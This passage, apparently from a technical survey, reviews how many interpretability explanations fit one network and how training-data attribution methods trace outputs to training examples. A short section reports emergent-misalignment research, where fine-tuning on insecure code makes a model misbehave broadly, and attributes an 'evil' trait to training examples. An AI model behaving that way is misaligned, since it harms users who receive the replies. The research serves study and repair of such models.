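Replacing Texas with California inside Haiku doesn't rule out a second explanation of the answer, with different features and steps, that would pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines a single value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria equally well.

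### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can list all the possible explanations of a very small network, but not of Haiku. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. It then counted the explanations that meet the field's standards in two ways, one starting from the network and the other from an algorithm.

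Starting from the network, a program listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output and ran each one with everything else deleted. It found 85 that still computed XOR without error, which counted as perfect circuits. The program then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.3 count as 1, the neuron is an OR gate, but if the cut-off is 0.8, it is an AND gate. Each reading leaves different options for the next layer. The program kept every combination of readings that stayed consistent through to the output, an average of 535.8 per circuit and 45,543 in total.

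Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms, both formulas for XOR, and tried every way of mapping their intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They tested each mapping with interchange interventions and counted it as perfect if the network and the formula agreed after every intervention. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula, after excluding those already covered by a broader mapping.

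I would not read all of these as rival theories.

In a second XOR network, the researchers tried all 56 formulas up to a fixed depth, and four fitted. Two of the four use the same neurons, but a neuron labeled AND in one is labeled NAND, its negation, in the other. These two look like one explanation with the names of 0 and 1 swapped. The count that starts from circuits excludes such swaps, but its standard is weaker because an interpretation only has to fit the recorded activations. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they passed interventions.

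As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the program skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

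So many explanations may fit a network that computes a single gate because the network has more neurons than it needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, but showed no clear decline after that. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, so there may be fewer alternative explanations for each one, but the levelling off gives no reason to expect only one explanation per task.

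These are toy networks, and the paper acknowledges that its results may not carry over to language models. The only larger network it tested tells handwritten 0s from 1s, and the program found 3,209 valid circuits in that network's last layers. But those hidden layers had only three neurons each, so the program was still searching a tiny network, this time attached to a bigger one.

An even smaller example, from Méloux and colleagues' paper on dead salmons, shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let an input X be 0 or 1, let two neurons P and Q each copy X, and let the output be 1 if either neuron is 1. If we delete either P or Q, the network still gives the right output, so the circuits {P}, {Q} and {P, Q} are all perfect. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {P} and {Q}, and no rule about simplicity can break it, because swapping the two neurons leaves the network unchanged.

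Interventions can settle which circuit is right. If we set P to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {Q} predicts 0, so {Q} is ruled out. Setting Q to 1 instead rules out {P}, which leaves only {P, Q}. More kinds of intervention can therefore reduce the number of possible explanations, but in this example we knew which two neurons to set.

### Circuits that barely overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a test on a real language model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task, in which the model has to choose "Mary" over "John". Like Wang and colleagues, they searched for a circuit, but they used gradient descent over the connections between components. They then searched again with a penalty for every connection the first circuit had used.

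The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. As Chen and colleagues found more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit of only three connections, and none of the three was necessary, because the search found other good circuits without it.

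Chen and colleagues argue that this differs from self-repair, where a backup acts only after something else fails, because several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. Their figures give some reason for doubt. With the first circuit deleted, the model chooses the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though about 93% of the second circuit remains and that circuit was perfect by itself. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is disabled. The latter would show only that the second circuit can do the task, not that the model normally uses it.

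### Every subset of twelve neurons

Cammarata's essay for Goodfire describes a test in which Qwen3-32B is asked a riddle about who killed the father of the Lion King's hero. The model answers "Scar", but after researchers remove 18 neurons, it answers "Simba", the hero's name. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. This suggests that the 18 neurons matter, but removing only ten of them, or ten other neurons, might have changed the answer too.

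In November 2026, Yavuz examined this in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*). Yavuz selected these groups independently and did not test Goodfire's 18. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test all of them. The questions had two steps, like the riddle, and the intervention copied the neurons' activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

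Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while patching random neurons never did. In 8 of the 28 cases a single neuron was enough, and no case needed more than eight. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate answer. At a margin of 4, the right answer is about 55 times as likely as the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

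This pattern could arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6. If the margin is 2, any four neurons are enough to change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 5, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The effects of Yavuz's neurons were fairly close to additive, so two separate subsets that each change the answer may be parts of one large sum rather than two mechanisms.

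Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying the relevant information. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the 12 neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from questions about *other* capitals changed nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depends on that constant signal, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about Paris. Patching in activations from a similar question can reveal this problem when a random-neuron control cannot.

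### Different analysts, different circuits

Researchers who study the same behaviour with the same software still have to choose settings. Mahale measured how much these choices matter for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small in *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026). The study varied seven settings: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

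A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is small, medium or large. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of analyses and n_c the number that support claim c. If five of ten analyses pointed to early layers, three to late and two to middle, F would be 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 69%. The measured rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, a large circuit in early layers, had the support of 41% of the analyses, and the next, a small circuit in late layers, had 28%. Fixing the metric, the most influential single choice, still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

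The two leading claims, which Mahale describes as contradictory, come from circuits of very different sizes. A third of the analyses gave circuits of ten connections, and more than a third gave circuits of 5,000 or 10,000. Both claims could be true, because the behaviour could easily depend on many early components and also on a few connections in late layers. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits.

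The circuits' accuracy on the task also varied, from 51%, which is close to guessing, to 95%. Some of the disagreement is therefore among circuits that few researchers would accept as explanations. The flip rates of 51% and 57% for circuits with 1,000 and 2,000 connections are harder to dismiss. The result so far covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on another model.

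This matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim based on a circuit only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. Even the loosest version of this rule requires 80% support, about twice what the leading claim received. An advantage of the rule is that regulators don't have to decide which settings are correct. But it would reject a true claim if most of the accepted methods were bad.

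### Networks that have learned nothing

In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then computes

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network. With 100 copies, three of which match it, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

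In the test on linear probes, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Even random weights give different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with words like "awful". For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

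A third experiment examined reports that language models represent where places are. In Pythia-160m, a probe on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained layers explained somewhat more than the probe on the embeddings, and by the last layer they explained clearly more than probes on the random layers. The trained layers seem to add geographical structure, but much of what a probe finds is already in the word embeddings.

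Passing the test is a minimal requirement, as the paper notes. The test can show that training put something into the network, but 85 circuits could all pass it. The paper's broader proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors, and then report every explanation that fits about equally well. For neurons P and Q, researchers who had only deletion results would have to report that either neuron is enough.

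The remedy depends on the source of the ambiguity. If the allowed explanations are too flexible, as with the unrestricted maps that can align any algorithm with any network, researchers should restrict them. If the network contains several routes that could each produce the output, researchers need more varied interventions. Under the proposal, researchers could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers would be able to see that choice.

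### Networks built around a known mechanism

A more direct test is to build a network around a known mechanism and see whether a method finds it. Tracr, released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows what each part does. InterpBench, from 2024, contains networks trained to follow a chosen algorithm, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues reported that ACDC, their automated circuit search, fully recovered the circuit of a toy model.

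Success on such a test rules out some failures, and a method that cannot find a planted mechanism deserves little trust elsewhere. But a compiled network has only one intended mechanism, so it doesn't test whether a method would notice a second. Chen and colleagues also object that the scoring assumes a single correct answer. If a trained network contained another subnetwork that did the task, the scoring would penalize a method for correctly finding it.

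The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, also uses ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. It gives higher scores to circuits that preserve the model's performance with fewer components. Chen and colleagues' two circuits share almost nothing, but they have similar sizes and equal accuracy, so this kind of score could hardly distinguish them.

### Grouping equivalent explanations

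A behaviour may have more than one valid explanation. A chemist and a physicist can both explain why water boils, and physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. But the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted for XOR address the same behaviour at the same level of detail, and they give conflicting accounts of which neurons compute what. Some of them may still be equivalent, like the two formulas that differed only in the names of 0 and 1.

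Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to recognise such cases across models without naming the algorithm. They make a variant of one model by changing parts that don't matter to its mechanism, then check whether the variant's activations are closer to the original's than to a second model's. If the two models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer to the original only about half the time. Their score is 1 when the models are indistinguishable and 0 when the variant is always closer to the original.

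To calibrate the score, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count. They built a transformer for each program and used InterpBench's technique to make 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The method therefore detected the differences built into the models and roughly how large they were.

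On the indirect-object task, similarity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This matches earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But Sun and Toneva made their variants by altering components outside those published circuits. If other circuits do the task equally well, as Chen and colleagues argue, it is unclear which components are safe to alter.

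One could also give up on readable explanations and look for a property that the evidence does determine. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) treat a transformer's layers as steps in time and fit a matrix that predicts a description of the residual stream at each layer from the one before. They prove that, under their assumptions, the matrix's eigenvalues do not depend on the choice of coordinates, and the error in estimating them from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. But one cannot tell from the eigenvalues why a model wrote "Mary". The associated directions also predicted the effects of ablations on the indirect-object task less well than principal components, a much simpler method. Dhor and Chen conclude that the object that can be identified is different from the one that people can read.

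### When a useful explanation is enough

Another reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. If a circuit lets engineers predict and control a model, they may not care that 84 others would work equally well. This is reasonable for some purposes. For example, someone who wants to turn "Scar" into "Simba" needs only one group of neurons that works.

Accepting one useful explanation when several may fit is less reasonable for repairs and investigations. To remove a dangerous ability, engineers have to disable every route that can produce it, so finding one sufficient circuit is only a start. An investigator who asks why a model gave a harmful reply needs the route it took that time. Tests of usefulness also need a control, because an explanation can help with a task for reasons unrelated to its truth, or help no more than one from a random network.

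### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a narrower problem, that a circuit can change when researchers add or remove a few example prompts. Their program deletes each example with probability p, runs a circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error, and drops components on which the runs disagree. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions it certifies then stay the same under any r changes to the examples, where

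r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the result is 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion and stronger guarantees, covering up to 59 changes.

On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit for GPT-2 small was as accurate as the ordinary one and used 58% fewer connections. But the guarantee covers only the examples, and Mahale's analyses differed mostly for other reasons, such as the metric. A search that always picked P over Q would also be perfectly stable, even though Q would work just as well.

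On a set of difficult photographs, the full image classifier was right 7% of the time, while its certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Anani and colleagues present this as better generalisation, but they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. A circuit that is right where the model is wrong also can't explain the model's answers on those images, even if it is stable.

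### How often papers state their assumptions

If no method can guarantee a unique cause, researchers can at least state their assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) reports an audit of ten well-known papers, none of which had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required. Six discussed some of these assumptions and four stated none. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness in place of an argument that the proposed mechanism was the cause, and three more did this in part.

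A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The ten papers are better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and a single coder judged them, so we cannot infer from them how common the omission is.

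Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and on what basis, list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. For the indirect-object circuit, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every route to the answer. Lin and Liu unfairly say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes. Wang and colleagues reported both the backup heads and the failures of their own completeness test. Because they disclosed these, later researchers knew where the account was incomplete.

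Lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, so Lin and Liu would ask reviewers to check that each assumption comes with a result that would count against it. For example, a researcher using an attribution graph could state that the frozen attention patterns don't matter to the conclusion, then repeat the intervention with those patterns free to change.

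## Tracing an output to training data by retraining and by estimate

Circuits and attribution graphs describe how a trained model processes a prompt, but not how training produced its weights. Training data attribution aims to determine how the output would differ if a particular example had been absent from the training data. Because retraining without the example takes so much computation, researchers have also developed several ways to estimate the difference.

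### Leaving out one example

Give each training example a weight, 1 if it is in the training data and 0 if it is absent. Let f(w) be a measurement of the model trained with weights w, such as its loss on the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". The leave-one-out effect of example i is

f(wᵢ = 0, all others 1) − f(all weights 1)

If this is positive, the loss would have been higher without the example, so the example helped the model produce the sentence.

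Measuring the separate effect of each of a million documents by retraining takes a million extra training runs. Even spot checks take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its estimates by retraining.

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Suppose that removing a page raises the loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher would need about 20,000 runs with the page and 20,000 without it for the measured effect to be twice its standard error.

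Such an average describes the training procedure, but people often want to know about one specific model, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC*. They keep the initial weights and the data order fixed, so any difference between two runs comes from the data. This comes closer to answering what someone investigating a single output would ask, but the answer may not hold for other seeds.

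### Datamodels

If each training run is cheap, researchers can learn the effects of many examples at once. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each test image, they recorded the margin, which is the logit of the right class minus the highest wrong logit. They then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel:

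predicted margin = b + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the half used for that run and 0 otherwise. If a cat photograph has a coefficient of 0.3, including the photograph raises the predicted margin by 0.3.

On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins. For about half of the test images, the coefficients also identified a set of fewer than 200 training images whose removal made the classifier get that image wrong. But the method relies on repeated retraining, which was practical because each classifier took only 17 seconds to train. It does not extend to large language models, which take far longer.

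The usual test for other attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), grew out of datamodels. Researchers remove random subsets of the data, retrain each time, and rank the subsets twice, once by the measured result and once by the method's prediction. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If the predicted order of four subsets is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the score is 0.8. Each subset contains many examples, so a method can score well and still be wrong about a particular document.

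### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining. Suppose training has reached the minimum of the average loss J(θ), where the gradient is zero. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss L_z on example z. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum

∇J(θ + Δ) + ε∇L_z(θ + Δ) = 0

For small changes, ∇J(θ + Δ) is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. This gives

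Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L_z(θ)

Each of the n examples has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. The estimated change in a measurement m of the model is then

(1/n) ∇m · H⁻¹∇L_z

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each value x. Training it on 2, 4, 6 and 12 sets θ to their mean, 6. The second derivative, H, is 1, and the gradient on 12 is 6 − 12 = −6. The formula predicts that removing 12 changes θ by −6/4 = −1.5, to 4.5. Retraining on 2, 4 and 6 gives their mean, 4.

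The prediction is off because the formula still divides by four when only three values remain. With a million values, this error would be negligible for one removal, but it can still be large for a group. The formula predicts no change from removing 6, which equals the mean, so it also predicts 4.5 for removing 6 and 12 together, but the mean of the remaining values, 2 and 4, is 3.

Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the formula. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers rarely train until the loss reaches a minimum, and that the loss surface is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. If any direction is flat, H has no inverse. Damping, a common fix, adds a constant to the curvature. In the example, adding 0.5 changes the prediction to 6 − 6/(4 × 1.5) = 5, which is further from the true value.

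The repaired formula therefore no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that it is closer to estimating how the finished model would change if it were trained a little further to fit the example less well, with penalties for changing its weights and its other predictions. This can differ from the leave-one-out effect if an early example set training on a different course, because small adjustments to the finished model would not undo that.

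### Making the formula affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves only the dot product of two gradients. EK-FAC, a more careful method, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

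In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models for the first time, including one with 52 billion parameters. They examined the highest-scoring training sequences by hand. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning. Grosse and colleagues also reported more abstract connections in larger models, but found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a sequence appeared in the opposite order.

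Later work with EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters found that the 500 highest-scoring documents included support for a given fact in only 30–55% of cases. The scores could still be right, because a document can state a fact without having affected the model.

Storing the gradients is another obstacle. In a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the gradient for one example has about 2.4 million numbers. Multiplying the gradient by random matrices on both sides can shrink it to 96 × 384, or 36,864 numbers, while roughly preserving dot products. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses this further by storing one column of 384 numbers and one row of 96, whose product approximates the shrunken gradient. This and a simpler approximation of the curvature reduced the time to score 1,000 outputs against 233,000 examples from 211 seconds to 7.

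Li and colleagues also applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 3.8 million examples. At that size they used a tail-patch test, which trains the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measures how much the output's probability changes. This measures the effect of seeing the examples again, which may differ from the effect of never having seen them.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against controlled retraining. They chose a grammatical construction, such as reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), and used a parser to remove sentences containing it from the training data. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the full data and another on the filtered data, with up to 5.6 billion tokens, and looked for test sentences that only the first model got right. The removed sentences, as a group, probably caused the difference on those test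 sentences, although the two runs also used different data orders. They then checked whether three influence methods gave the removed sentences high scores, and repeated the test with facts instead of grammatical constructions.

The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but not all of them contained the construction or the fact. The proportion that did varied with the method, the model size and the property. Some of the examples that did not may still be real causes. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Dai and colleagues in which removing influential sentences *without* the construction lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

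### Following the training run

Trajectory methods follow the steps of the actual training run, so they don't need to assume that training reached a minimum. If example z was used in step t, leaving it out would have shifted the weights by about η∇L_z, where η is the learning rate. Each later step of plain gradient descent multiplies that shift by (I − ηH), where H is the Hessian at that step. In a model with one weight, if the curvature is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies the shift by 0.8, so about 11% of it remains after ten steps.

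Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the results of retraining with an example left out of one step. They traced much of the error to the formula's assumption of plain gradient descent. Developers generally use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. At the lowest learning rates, correcting the formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. At Llama's highest learning rate, the correlation was only 0.28 even with the correction.

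Most of the remaining error came from assuming that small changes have proportional effects. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run, so the estimates were least reliable for examples seen early in training.

MAGIC backpropagates through the whole training run to compute how the final measurement responds to each example's weight. The algorithm comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, then repeated the fine-tuning without random sets of 1% of the examples. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results, while two earlier methods did no better than chance. Removing more of the data made MAGIC's predictions less accurate.

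Each output requires its own computation, which takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such computation can predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data. The method therefore suits someone investigating a single output from a fine-tuned model.

The method works less well for a whole training run from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on web text and four types of arithmetic text. In the smaller model, the derivatives grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.17–0.22, which was not significantly better than chance.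 In the larger model, the LDS over windows of 100 steps was 0.86–0.99.

Even accurate rankings of individual blocks of text applied only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, correlations between the old and new rankings of the same blocks ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. This is not a fault if the question is why one particular model produced an output, but a high score in one run is poor evidence that a document generally teaches models to produce that output.

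The type of text had more consistent effects. Worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. Although their average score was close to zero, the model solved none of 200 test problems when the team removed all the worked examples and continued training, compared with 148 when the team removed the same amount of random text. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the ability to follow that format as well as to do the arithmetic.

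### Reversing the question

Because H is symmetric, swapping the output and the training example doesn't change the product of gradients in the influence formula. One can therefore train the model on the output and see which training texts its loss changes on. Berdoz and colleagues train two copies of the finished model, one for ten gradient steps that make the output more likely and the other for ten that make it less likely. They score each training text by the absolute difference between its losses under the two resulting models.

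The team tested the method on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts. In the tail-patch test on Wikipedia, the ten highest-scoring texts changed the output's probability by 78% on average, against 57% for texts found by keyword search and 9% for random texts. With only the highest-scoring text, keyword search did better. The team also retrained the literary model without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring texts for four outputs. Removing these texts raised the loss on those outputs more than removing texts chosen by three other methods. The retraining results are direct evidence, but they cover only four outputs. Because the scores are absolute values, they don't show whether a text made the output more or less likely.

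### Disagreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, internal activations, separate embedding models or shared words. They agreed partially when they used the same type of information and little when they used different types. The study did no retraining, so it cannot show which methods were right.

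Document rankings from simple gradient similarity and from influence functions had almost no correlation on average, yet each could be used to predict fairly well which of two documents was higher in the other. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about pairs of documents that a correlation over the full ranking misses. But their test fits a separate formula for each output, and that formula can reverse the order. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from rankings that match on some outputs and are reversed on others.

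The choice of method can thus determine which documents appear responsible. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

### Attributing a concept

An influence function for a violent reply might find training texts that share its legal vocabulary, even if the investigator wants to know where the violence came from. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output's loss with the activation of a chosen direction inside the model, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. If v is the direction and a the activation on the test prompt, the score is

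∇(v · a) · H⁻¹∇L_z

with the gradients taken with respect to the weights. It estimates how a training example affects the model's tendency to activate that direction.

They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, and used another language model to rate how "evil" the replies were. They then removed the highest-scoring training examples and retrained. Across all four datasets, Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence functions at separating examples that increased the trait from those that reduced it.

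A much faster version ignores the Hessian and most of the gradient calculation. It scores each training example by v · a, the example's activation along the direction. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a real collection of conversations, fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same measured capability as fine-tuning on all of them, with an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3. But it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of flawed mathematics solutions, where the training text did not resemble the behaviour Kowal and colleagues were measuring.

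The retraining shows that the selected examples affected the behaviour, but not that they did so through the chosen direction, which might detect the trait without causing it.

### When many documents each suffice

When many training pages state that Austin is the capital of Texas, the model's answer is overdetermined, so removing any one page can leave the answer unchanged. More compute or a better Hessian approximation would not reveal an effect in that case, because the page's true leave-one-out effect is zero.

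*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured a similar effect for facts repeated in a document a model was reading. In 41–56% of cases, removing one copy left the answer unchanged, but removing every copy changed it. The share may differ for training data.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how repetition affects existing methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so that only their documents could have taught the model those facts. They varied one property of the data at a time, including the number of documents per fact and the presence of distractors, which resembled the test question but concerned something else.

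If N documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of them it ranks in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, the recall of TRAK, a method based on projected gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. The number of facts had less effect. Keyword search did well throughout, but the invented names made this easy.

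Part of the failure came from the choice of loss. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

At p = 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss is therefore only a hundredth the size of the gradient of the log-odds. Repeating a fact probably makes this worse, because the model becomes more confident about the tokens that state it. Most methods also average over all of a document's tokens, so the irrelevant ones outweigh the few that matter. In one setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, using the log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00.

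A method has high recall if it finds the documents that state the fact. If 50 documents state it, even a perfect leave-one-out estimate might have low recall. Stronger evidence for the new loss comes from an existing benchmark, on which Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Using the new loss with TRAK increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40%.

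One solution is to remove whole groups, such as every page that names Austin as the capital. But it is hard to find every member of a group, including paraphrases. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that collecting the examples with the highest individual scores tends to over-count near-duplicates. A group can also contain irrelevant pages, and the experiment can't show which ones they are. Removing a large group also changes the proportions of the remaining data. When Lee and colleagues removed web text, the share of arithmetic rose from 50% to 57%, so the improvement they saw might have come from the larger share of arithmetic.

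Another solution is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, from game theory. A document's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the documents are added one at a time, in every possible order. If any one of three documents is enough to produce the output, only the first of them to be added makes a change. Each document comes before the other two in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

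An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, which means 2ⁿ models for n training examples. Datamodels use only a sample of these subsets. When two pages are interchangeable, this method gives each a coefficient of one half. But with 50 interchangeable pages, a random half of the data almost always contains another copy, so the coefficients shrink towards zero.

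*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes a faster method, In-Run Data Shapley, which approximates the values during a single training run. If the approximation keeps only first-order terms, it assumes that the examples' effects within a training step add up. Each example then gets the same credit whatever order they are added in, so the calculation cannot detect that two examples in that step are substitutes.

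Even exact Shapley values don't show how documents combine to produce an output. Three pages each get a third of the credit whether any one is enough, any two are needed, or all three are. Deleting one page would have prevented the output only if all three were needed, and the equal shares don't show whether they were. Equal shares may still be a fair way to divide a royalty.

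## Marks planted in training data and in models

If 50 web pages state the same fact, a model's answer doesn't show which of them it learned the fact from. Before training, someone who controls one of those pages can add a mark that no other page would contain, such as a long random number, and later test the model for it. This resembles Salmon's mark-transmission principle, but choosing the mark at random also makes it possible to calculate how likely the mark was to appear by chance, which Salmon's principle did not.

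### Canaries

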